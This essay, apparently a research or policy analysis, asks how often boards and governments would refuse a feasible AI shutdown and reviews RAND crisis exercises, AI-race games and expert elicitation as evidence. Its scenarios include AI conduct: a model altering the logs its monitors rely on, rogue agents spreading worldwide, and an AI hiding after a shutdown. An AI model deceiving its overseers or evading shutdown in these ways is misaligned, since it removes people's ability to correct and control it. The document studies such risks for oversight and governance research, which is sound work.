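# Estimating the probability of refusing an AI shutdown with wargames and expert elicitation

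## What it means to refuse a feasible AI shutdown, and what number is wanted

Refusing an AI shutdown means leaving an AI system running after a warning about it, despite having the means and authority to stop it. Those who might face the choice include company directors, chief executives, ministers and heads of government. Most research on AI risk is about whether an advanced system could escape human control or keep people from switching it off. How often people would decline to use a working switch is a question about institutions. The evidence on it is scattered across crisis exercises with officials, games of the AI race, written scenarios, surveys of experts, behavioural experiments and decisions that companies and governments have already made. Nobody seems to have published a refusal rate from an exercise or an expert panel, so anyone who wants a number has to define what it measures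 and then construct an estimate.

Suppose the head of safety at an AI company tells its board on a Thursday evening that the newest model has probably been altering the logs its human monitors rely on. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Engineers can stop every copy of the model within an hour, and nobody doubts that the off switch works. On Monday morning the model is due to start running the company's main computing cluster, after which stopping it may no longer be possible. With a rival company two months behind, the board may well not want to halt the model.

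### Unable or unwilling

Standard definitions of losing control of AI don't cover that board, because they concern what people can no longer do. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, equates loss of control with "losing the ability to control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe scenarios: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The list omits whether the people in charge would be willing to shut the system down. Technical work on the shutdown problem also focuses on the machine. *Revisiting the shutdown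 problem* (2026) describes the task as designing agents that behave appropriately when someone tries to turn them off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer. It notes that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, but releasing a system is a different decision from declining to stop one.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish more clearly between being able to stop and stopping. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping frontier AI work on demand. The "Halt" is the stopping itself, which depends on political will, so a government could finish the Off Switch and never carry out a Halt.

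Pilots rarely abort unstable landings, even though they have the means, the authority and a duty to do so. When an approach is unstable (too fast or too high, for example), the pilot is supposed to climb away and try again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, cites a finding that only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way. The other 97% can't be taken as the rate at which a board would refuse to shut down an AI, since landing is routine work and a board may face its choice only once. But the figure does show that a working switch and a clear rule are not enough to ensure that people stop.

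Inability and unwillingness are harder to tell apart when stopping an AI is possible but ruinous. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition defines it as one where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer definition can therefore include cases where people are able to regain control but unwilling to accept the consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a similar middle category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that people could contain, though doing so might require great sacrifice.

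*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades the possible responses by severity. The lightest isolate a single system or increase monitoring. Heavier ones shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and the most extreme cut off electricity and accept catastrophic collateral damage. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to authorise drastic measures more readily if they know that the harm will be manageable. If that is right, the probability of refusal rises with the harm a shutdown would do, and no single estimate applies to every shutdown.

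A workable rule is that a halt is feasible if the decision-maker has the technical means and the authority to carry it out in time, however harmful or expensive it would be. A cabinet that could cut power to the data centres, but doesn't because the hospitals are on the same grid, has refused. Calling this a refusal doesn't imply blame, because the cabinet may have been right and the warning may turn out to be false. If the cabinet had no legal authority over the data centres, its failure to act would not be a refusal. Gruetzemacher counts among the accidental ways of losing control a society that is "unable to collectively decide" to shut its systems off. Under this rule, whether that counts as refusal depends on who holds the authority. If a cabinet holds it as a body and is still arguing when time runs out, it has refused, even if every minister privately wanted to act.

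### Scoring a refusal

Two people watching the same meeting should score it alike, but Perez's study suggests how hard that is. Two language models from rival companies separately coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether a stop was available and used, available but unused, possible but absent (for want of a law or a technology), or not feasible. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models matched on feasibility in only about 60% of the incidents that the study kept. The main difficulty was with operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to, because it was unclear whether to code a stop as available or only possible.

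Written rules helped to a point. Over successive pilot versions, agreement on what had stopped the system rose from 0.23 to 0.77, but it fell to 0.46 across the full set of incidents. The scale corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the rule above, the troublesome operators did have a feasible halt, because feasibility depends on whether they had the power to stop the system, not on whether they had a duty to.

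For the invented board, an observer would need to write down some particulars before the meeting starts.

Here the board decides whether to shut down the AI, not the chief executive or the engineers. Authority to order a shutdown is scarce. Perez found a binding stop requirement in only seven of forty legal and voluntary instruments for governing AI. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. More than one party can also shape the decision. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

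The trigger here is the report from the head of safety. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American policy research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Whoever designs an exercise or a survey therefore has to invent one, and the rate of refusal will differ between a vague hint and a signed report.

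An estimated probability of refusal is close to useless without a stated target for the halt, because a board would probably switch off one model for a weekend far more readily than a government would close a country's data centres. Perez separates stops aimed at a running system from those aimed at a service, a product's presence on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy a model. Barnett and Scher have in mind a global moratorium on frontier development and deployment. In the invented case, the target is every copy of the model, inside and outside the company.

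The deadline is Monday morning, the last moment at which an order is sure to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* describes a scale of warnings on which operators can still intervene at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. The deadline matters because a board that doesn't act at Level 3 may be unable to stop the AI at Level 4. An observer who arrives only then will record that the board couldn't shut the AI down and miss that it had earlier refused to.

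With those particulars fixed, four codes cover what the board can do.

| Code | Rule | The board's case |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | The whole target is off by the deadline | Engineers stop every copy on Friday |
| Partly halted | Some of the target is off by the deadline, and the decision-makers keep the rest on | The board withdraws the model from customers but keeps it for in-house research |
| Delayed | The deadline passes with neither a halt nor a decision against one | The board asks outside experts for a second opinion by the following Thursday |
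| Declined | The decision-makers choose to keep the system running | The board votes to carry on with closer monitoring |

Declining to shut down an AI and delaying the shutdown both count as refusals, because either way the model keeps running for the time being. A director who wants to keep it running has an incentive to propose getting a second opinion rather than vote against the shutdown.

Partial halts are harder to classify. In this case, the copies about to take over the cluster are the in-house ones, so withdrawing the model from customers leaves the danger roughly unchanged. In another case, a partial halt might remove it. It is therefore better to give two refusal rates, one counting partial halts as compliance and one counting them as refusals. Suppose twenty runs of an exercise produce eight halts, five partial halts, three delays and four outright refusals. If delays count as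 refusals, the two rates are 7 in 20 (35%) and 12 in 20 (60%).

### The quantity wanted

What one wants to know is the refusal probability, the chance that a decision-maker refuses, given that a stated trigger has occurred and a halt is feasible. To see where it fits, suppose that there is an AI system which will escape control unless somebody stops it. The chance of losing control by way of a refusal is then

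P(trigger noticed) × P(halt feasible, given trigger) × P(refused, given both).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody notices the trigger with probability 0.5, that a halt is then still feasible with probability 0.6, and that the decision-makers then refuse it with probability 0.3. The probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other possible outcomes are that nobody notices the trigger (0.5), that somebody notices but a halt is no longer feasible (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20), and that the decision-makers halt the system (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21).

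The probabilities of all the outcomes without a halt add up to 0.79. This total differs from both the 0.3 and the 0.09, and an expert will probably give it if asked only "how likely is it that nobody shuts the system down?" Most of it comes from cases where nobody notices the danger or can shut the system down, and very little comes from directors voting no. The total is even higher without the assumption that a dangerous system exists, because it then includes cases where there was no trigger and nothing needed halting.

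Perez's headline result, that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents (972 of the 1,213 in the final analysis), can't be read as a refusal rate either. In 632 of the 972, a stop was possible but absent. In the other 340, a stop was available but unused. These look more like refusals, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because the coding did not require that anyone had received a warning. The database also collects reported harms, so it is unlikely to include halts that prevented harm.

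Multiplying the three factors is further complicated because they are not independent. Early warnings tend to be faint but come while a halt is still easy, whereas loud ones may come late. The International AI Safety Report describes this bind as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may do harm and those who wait may leave society exposed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all noticed warnings are faint, with a halt feasible 90% of the time and refused in half of those cases. The other half are loud, with a halt feasible 30% of the time and refused in a tenth of those cases. Average feasibility is still 0.6, and the plain average of the two refusal rates is still 0.3. But most of the feasible halts now follow faint warnings, where people refuse more, so the refusal probability across all feasible halts is 0.4 and the product is 0.12. An exercise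 that opens with an unmistakable disaster would measure only the 0.1 refusal rate for loud warnings and miss most of the refusals, which follow faint ones.

### What each method can observe

In a tabletop exercise, people play assigned roles and talk through their response to an unfolding scenario. A facilitator runs the session and introduces new information in pieces called injects. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of one such exercise at RAND. The participants played the senior national security committee that advises the US president, under a simulated National Security Advisor. They discussed courses of action and were asked to recommend one. An observer can record whether the group recommends a halt, which arguments persuaded the group, and which injects changed people's minds. But the group only gives advice, which a president can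 ignore.

A wargame adds opponents, along with rules or a referee to determine what the players' moves achieve. *AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of a race to superhuman AI, and its team has run an exercise with many of these features. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in that exercise, starting with a roll of the dice, in 30-minute rounds that each stood for a few months. Because someone else plays the rival, players fear falling behind a real opponent, and an observer can watch how that fear affects the decision about shutdown.

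The final score of a game is a poor guide to whether the players refused a shutdown. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a participant in another exercise based on *AI 2027* recalls that the players did shut the AI down internationally after a glaring warning. Locking everything down took them a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and they lost. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the players were willing to shut the AI down and the shutdown came too late to work, so the loss should be counted as a problem of feasibility, not refusal.

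A scenario study is a written story about how events might go. *AI 2027* branches on a committee's vote. In one ending, the leading company learns that its most capable model is misaligned (its goals conflict with its developers' intentions) and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story with two strong rivals only a month behind. Writers can detail why a committee might refuse a shutdown and the order in which it would learn the facts. But they also choose the ending, so counting endings doesn't measure how often a committee would refuse.

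Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting probabilities from experts and combining them. It is the only one of these methods that yields a probability directly, but it records beliefs about refusal rather than any act of refusal. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. If one expert says 20% and another says 60%, they may hold the same view of company boards but have different warnings in mind.

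## Crisis exercises with officials

The fullest public accounts of officials working through an AI crisis come from RAND's "Day After" exercises, which apply an older RAND method of crisis simulation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by the autumn of 2025, and the total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. That should be enough to estimate how often a group of officials refuses a shutdown, but RAND doesn't seem to have published an estimate. It designed the exercises to find out what governments lack in a crisis, and if a government lacks a way to shut down the AI, its officials never face that decision.

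### How a Day After exercise works

A session lasts two hours, and the players don't have to prepare. Ten to sixteen players usually act as the president's national security committee, which the facilitator chairs. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks like the present.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. The players also consider some courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the scenario jumps forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the expert briefs the players again. They discuss the new facts, advise the president on what to do next, and review what they had wanted to do in the first turn. Some groups also discuss what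 could have prevented the disaster.

Notetakers follow the whole discussion. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND analysts who watched the session then search the notes for the judgments the argument depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had written. The analysts compare several runs of a scenario before publishing a report, but they do not count decisions.

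A count of the committee's recommendations would measure only advice, and a president's own refusal rate could be quite different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee recommends a halt in 90% of runs and that a president follows its advice 80% of the time, whether it is for or against a halt. The chance of a halt is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The president refuses in 26% of crises, although the committee advises against a halt in only 10%.

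The role-play is also light. Players speak for the interests of the office they hold in the game, but RAND doesn't bind them to those interests or to the views of anyone who has held the post. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary can drop the Treasury's objection to closing the payment networks once the other players tire of it, whereas a real Treasury Secretary would be under pressure from bankers. Such objections are an obvious reason to refuse a halt, so light role-play probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

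### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and players discussed shutting things down in every run. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind the attacks. The players have to advise the president on whom to hold responsible, how to respond and how to prevent a repeat.

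A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Fifty people played, of whom 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
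|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth run resembled a government meeting. The third had twelve players, of whom one was an official and nine were junior analysts. If officials and analysts differ in how readily they would order a shutdown, an average over the four runs describes neither group. RAND also recruited the officials selectively, starting with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then adding agencies with national security duties, people recommended by earlier invitees, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. These officials have probably thought more about AI risk than the average cabinet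 member, but it's hard to say whether that makes them quicker to halt a system or more attached to it.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They asked whether it could switch off only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which those were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors as a list of what to unplug. The machines belonged to private companies, and many might have come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised robot may not obey an instruction to stop.

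Every group wanted to attack the AI agents once it learned they were responsible. The players' ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. But many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

Hardly any of this can count as refusal. In the first turn, the players don't know that the attacker is an AI, so they have no clear trigger for an AI shutdown. By the time they know, a halt is probably no longer feasible. The exercise is therefore mainly evidence about feasibility. That evidence is discouraging, because four groups in a row looked for a way to shut things down and doubted that they had one. The closest option to a feasible halt was isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players listed this among the steps worth taking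 regardless of who was behind the attack, which is some evidence of willingness.

There are also a few weaker signs of unwillingness, one of which comes from the argument over who was to blame for the attack. Players considered an attack by China an act of war that called for an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a president who is unsure who launched the attack has a reason to delay joining China in a shutdown, perhaps until the deadline has passed.

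The players also expected their emergency measures to do serious economic and social damage, and asked for estimates of that damage before going further. In every run, at least some of them argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during the attack. Whether to count this as opposition to a shutdown depends on what would be shut down. Their position is consistent with shutting down the rogue agents, but these players would presumably have opposed a moratorium on all frontier AI work.

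By contrast, Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about what might come next inclined players towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. How much players fear another attack depends on how the scenario is written. This one reports 26 deaths in the opening briefing and confirms the culprit in the next, so players don't have to worry about looking foolish over a false alarm. Real decision-makers would still be arguing about whether the report was right, so an exercise with such an obvious danger is likely to understate the probability of refusal.

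The courses of action listed for players can also influence the result. A player can easily support a shutdown if the staff paper lists it, but if the paper omits it, somebody has to come up with the policy, explain how it would work and persuade a dozen colleagues, all within two hours. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action during the series to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible if the aim is a better conversation, but it means that the four groups did not face quite the same choice. RAND could measure the list's influence by randomly assigning half the groups a list that includes a shutdown and half a list that doesn't, then comparing the refusal rates.

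In any case, four runs are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely. The group makes the recommendation, so the sample size is four, not fifty. Suppose all four groups had faced a feasible halt and recommended it. If r is the true refusal rate, the chance of four halts in a row is (1 − r)⁴, which only drops below 5% once r exceeds about 0.53. Four halts would therefore be compatible with groups refusing half the time. Bringing the upper limit on r below 5% would take 59 runs with no refusals. RAND has held more exercises than that, but it has spread them over at least nine scenarios.

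### When the government has backed the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three Day After sessions in which the government has a stake in the AI involved, unlike the committee that wants to stop the AI in Robot Insurgency. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

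Halting FlowGPT would mean withdrawing a product that criminals abuse, since the model has not escaped anyone's control. At this stage the government has some leverage over the developer, but it also has reasons not to use it. According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against the company meant admitting a governance failure and accepting the political and economic harm of turning on a strategic asset. In a real cabinet, some of the ministers deciding whether to stop the model might have announced the funding for it. A government that invests in a national AI champion may therefore gain influence over the company while also making itself more likely to refuse to shut down the company's model later.

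The cabinets also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer volunteered, which might be biased. A company that wants to keep selling its product would then largely decide how alarming the warning looks. Ministers could refuse a halt in good faith because they had heard that the problem was under control. Public money makes a halt embarrassing, but Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could also give a government leverage to demand more information, which could make the warning more reliable.

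The players also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Such debates can easily lead to delays. The deadline for the halt can pass while the cabinet is still discussing whether the attacks are a police matter, even if nobody opposes the halt or mentions it.

The players' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the AI model. This partial halt would appeal to ministers who want to act against the attacks without closing the company they paid for. In a setting like this, the refusal rate could be far lower if partial halts are counted as compliance than if they are counted as refusals.

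It's harder to say how often such motives would decide the outcome. The scenario included the state backing, so it is not surprising that players discussed it. The players also faced no real political consequences, such as losing a ministerial job over FlowGPT, which suggests that real cabinets would refuse more often than the ones in the game. But the victims of the cyberattacks were fictional too, and officials who faced real victims might act faster. Experiments that compare role-play with real decisions would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

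In the second turn, the players faced a competing model that was about as capable as FlowGPT, had few safety constraints and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. A government can order a company to stop a service, but it can't recall downloaded copies from users it can't identify. According to Shamir and colleagues, the new model eliminated the leverage the government had in the first turn.

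The two models now need separate scoring. Nobody can halt the open-weight model, so leaving it running is not a refusal. Stopping FlowGPT may be as feasible as before, but it would achieve much less because the criminals can switch to the other model. A cabinet that leaves FlowGPT running has still refused a feasible halt, but it now has a respectable argument for doing so. Some members might have voted to stop FlowGPT a turn earlier, while others might have welcomed an excuse to leave it running. An observer who records only the final position can't tell them apart. The score for FlowGPT should therefore come at the end of the first turn, before the rival model appears, because that was the last time a halt would have done much good.

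### A race with China

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a RAND scenario in which nobody gets hurt. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for direct support.

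The players had to decide how to respond to a rival and to a request for help. They had no warning that the company's system was dangerous, so there was no trigger and no shutdown to refuse. But Predd and colleagues describe a division among the players that would matter a great deal if a warning did come. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put safety first recommended steps that could give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

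In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including with China, once they knew about the rogue agents. The two scenarios had different players, but their different stories seem the likelier explanation for the contrast. Players have an obvious reason to work with China when a rogue AI is attacking everyone, and an obvious reason not to when they hear about a Chinese crash programme. A refusal rate from either scenario would therefore apply only to that scenario, not to officials' general attitude to shutdowns. The hardest case for a government would combine the two, with officials receiving a credible warning about an American model while China is close behind.

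*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with a larger disaster, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Meanwhile, states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. Even then, players debated whether it was more fruitful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors, and they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. So a catastrophe that everyone traces to AI doesn't necessarily lead officials to put restrictions on AI first. But this is different from refusing a shutdown, because switching off a model would not stop a virus that is already spreading.

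### Ambiguous warnings and obvious ones

An exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025 came close to the hard case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, including China.

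This trigger is much closer to what a company board or a government might actually face, and a system inside a lab may well still have a working off switch. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, respond proportionately and contain the problem. It doesn't say whether anyone proposed switching the system off or, if so, how the others responded. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

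Harvard's Red Horizon exercise in 2018 included a decision to stop an AI. Up to 70 people play in these exercises, in teams representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. According to the Davis Center's *Race Against the AI*, a software crash in the 2018 game put an AI in charge of the American arsenal with the goal of winning, and it prepared a nuclear first strike. A clock on the screen counted down from fifty seconds. The American team asked how to shut the AI down, and a specialist cancelled the weapons by hand with about five seconds left. We can learn very little about refusal from this one case, because the players gave up nothing by stopping the launch, and failing to stop it meant nuclear war.

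*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 where Canadian officials discussed AI shutdowns but did not have to order one. The Privy Council Office, which is part of the Canadian government, held the workshop with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. They considered several futures for AI, including one with a superintelligence that nobody can control. The proposed responses to that future include "kill switches" and the ability to prevent anyone in the world from building such a system.

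Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their measures for effectiveness and deliberately didn't limit them to what was politically feasible. They assume that steps which look impossible today may suddenly become acceptable once policymakers and the public see how severe and imminent the danger is. They therefore expect governments to become less likely to refuse a shutdown as warnings become more serious. That seems plausible, but in their own account of a rogue superintelligence, it is most likely too late to stop the system once it exists. Governments might agree to a shutdown at about the time it stops being possible.

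Other exercises leave even less of a public record. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, met for the first federal exercise on an AI security incident. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, which is standard practice for such events. AI companies also hold their own exercises. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading labs have been rehearsing for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. The company exercises might be the most informative, since executives would often be the people able to shut down an AI.

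Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects to the companies' rehearsals because they follow an old script from cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. The objection applies to some extent to any exercise that starts after the disaster, because playing through a crisis provides no evidence that it will happen. The exercise can still be evidence of what people would do in that crisis, which is all that estimating the probability of refusal requires. The more serious problem for that estimate is that such an exercise skips the faint early warnings.

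### Getting a refusal rate from these exercises

Girven writes of RAND's exercises that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises and incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to legislate in advance. On that view, an exercise should show what to build and plan before a crisis. Discovering that nobody knows which machines to unplug is useful regardless of how the players would have voted.

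The same sessions could still serve both purposes. Girven says that each run adds data, including the players' decisions and moments of hesitation. If the notes are detailed enough, two people could use them to independently code each session where a halt was feasible as halted, partly halted, delayed or declined. That might exclude almost all of the Robot Insurgency sessions, but RAND has records of many others.

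A new scenario would work better. Smith and colleagues already plan to vary Robot Insurgency, for instance by giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. A new version could also give players a tested off switch, clear legal authority and a deadline within the session, while leaving them unsure whether the warning is true. Players could vote privately before and after the discussion, which would show whether it had turned them against a halt.

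Some groups should probably play a company's board, because private firms carry out most frontier AI research and deployment. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) make this point in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, where they draw on five RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do about the risks. With a dozen players in each two-hour session, 59 runs would take about 1,400 hours of players' time, which is feasible given that RAND used roughly as much for its first 52 runs.

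## Games of the AI race and the scenarios written from them

RAND's players advise a president, and nobody plays the other side. In games of the AI race, some players run the companies and decide whether to deploy an AI. They compete with other players who may deploy one first, so their position is closer to that of a real board. Two such games have a public record. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge designed Intelligence Rising, and its facilitators have published a study of 43 games. The AI Futures Project runs the other, and a few players have described their sessions. The study of Intelligence Rising reports a result that could easily be mistaken for a refusal rate.

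### How Intelligence Rising works

Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, typically the United States, China, an American firm such as Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Most games have eight to twelve players, so each team has two or three people.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain the rules in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Each turn stands for about two years. A team writes down two policy actions in its own words, such as signing a treaty or poaching a rival's researchers, and divides its research effort among projects. All the teams commit to their moves before they learn the others' moves, and the facilitator then works out the results. A team can also keep its actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them privately.

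Teams advance through four levels of technology by doing research. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Safety projects draw on the same research effort, so a team that takes them on advances more slowly. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which help the facilitator decide, for instance, whether China steals Alphabet's research.

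When a team deploys an AI from the top level, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If two teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if either AI is unsafe. If each AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If one team held back, that chance would rise to 70%, but its rival might well win.

### What the facilitators remember

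The 43 games ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. The study's evidence is three facilitators' memories of the games. The facilitators were meant to fill in a form after each game, but forms exist for only 17. A colleague who had not run any of the games gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms. The three then separately listed their answers to some broad questions about the future of AI and the players' behaviour, and together sorted the answers into groups. None of the questions was about how often players halted an AI, and most of the findings are worded with "usually" or "often" rather than given as counts.

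Gruetzemacher and his colleagues report that races in their games often end in last-minute talks between the American and Chinese governments, especially when players portray the two countries' leaders realistically. The two governments usually fail to agree on terms. They were negotiating a joint halt, which neither could carry out alone, so the failure doesn't show that either refused to shut down its own programme. Each could presumably have done so, but the researchers don't say whether anyone proposed it or whether a specific warning had prompted the talks. The time pressure is also partly artificial, because a game lasts about four and a half hours on average and the talks may collapse because the session is nearly over.

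A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but breaches were common. The facilitator can test an agreement by asking each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties put little work into verification. Usually at least one party cheats, and it tends to be a team with high research capacity. As an example of the widespread deceit, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the Microsoft team signing a treaty against advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then carrying on in secret.

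These breaches reveal less about each player than they seem to. If four parties sign and each cheats independently with probability 0.16, the chance that all four comply is 0.84⁴, or about 0.5. About half of these agreements would therefore have at least one cheat, even though each party complies 84% of the time. A private question from the facilitator may also give a player the idea of cheating.

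### The choice nobody took

At the last decision in the game, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the option of waiting in almost all the games. This is the finding that could be mistaken for a refusal rate. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and those playing companies had often spent much of the game telling everyone else how important safety was.

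If forty teams had faced this choice and all forty had gone ahead, the usual 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate of going ahead would be about 93%, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 0.05. But this bound accounts only for chance, and other problems with the estimate are larger.

The games in which players were most cautious may never reach the last decision, whether to deploy. The facilitators recall players who paused AI development before it reached the top level, and say that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 groups receive a warning, 40 pause early, and the other 60 continue and deploy. The rate of refusing to stop is 100% among the groups that reach the last decision, but only 60% among all the groups that received a warning.

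The teams also had no evidence about a particular system, such as a report that a head of safety might bring to a board saying that a model has been altering its logs. They knew that the dice could go against them, but that is a general risk, and someone might accept it and still act on such a report.

Teams may also deploy because the game is nearly over. A real company that waits a month gets a month of tests, but a team that waits on the last turn gains nothing, loses its chance to win, and never finds out how the dice would have landed. I expect curiosity alone to push some teams into deploying.

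So the finding supports a fairly narrow claim, that people who understand the danger will still take the risk on the last move of a race. Calculating a refusal rate from future games would take little extra work. Facilitators already use the form to rate eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They could also record what warning a team received, whether the team could still stop, and what it did before the deadline.

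### Players, referees and rules

Players of Intelligence Rising are unusual. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, while AI companies accounted for only four.

People who have read a lot about AI races know how a reckless company is expected to behave, and may play one accordingly. Their choices would then reflect what they think of AI companies more than what they would do in charge of one. So the fact that even these players never waited doesn't show that real executives would refuse even more often.

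The same problem affects the finding that teams playing the Chinese government tend to take safety seriously, while companies act more irresponsibly than either government near the end of the game. Of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that players were more comfortable portraying Western actors, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The games may show how Europeans and Americans imagine the Chinese government, which is weak evidence about how it would respond to a warning.

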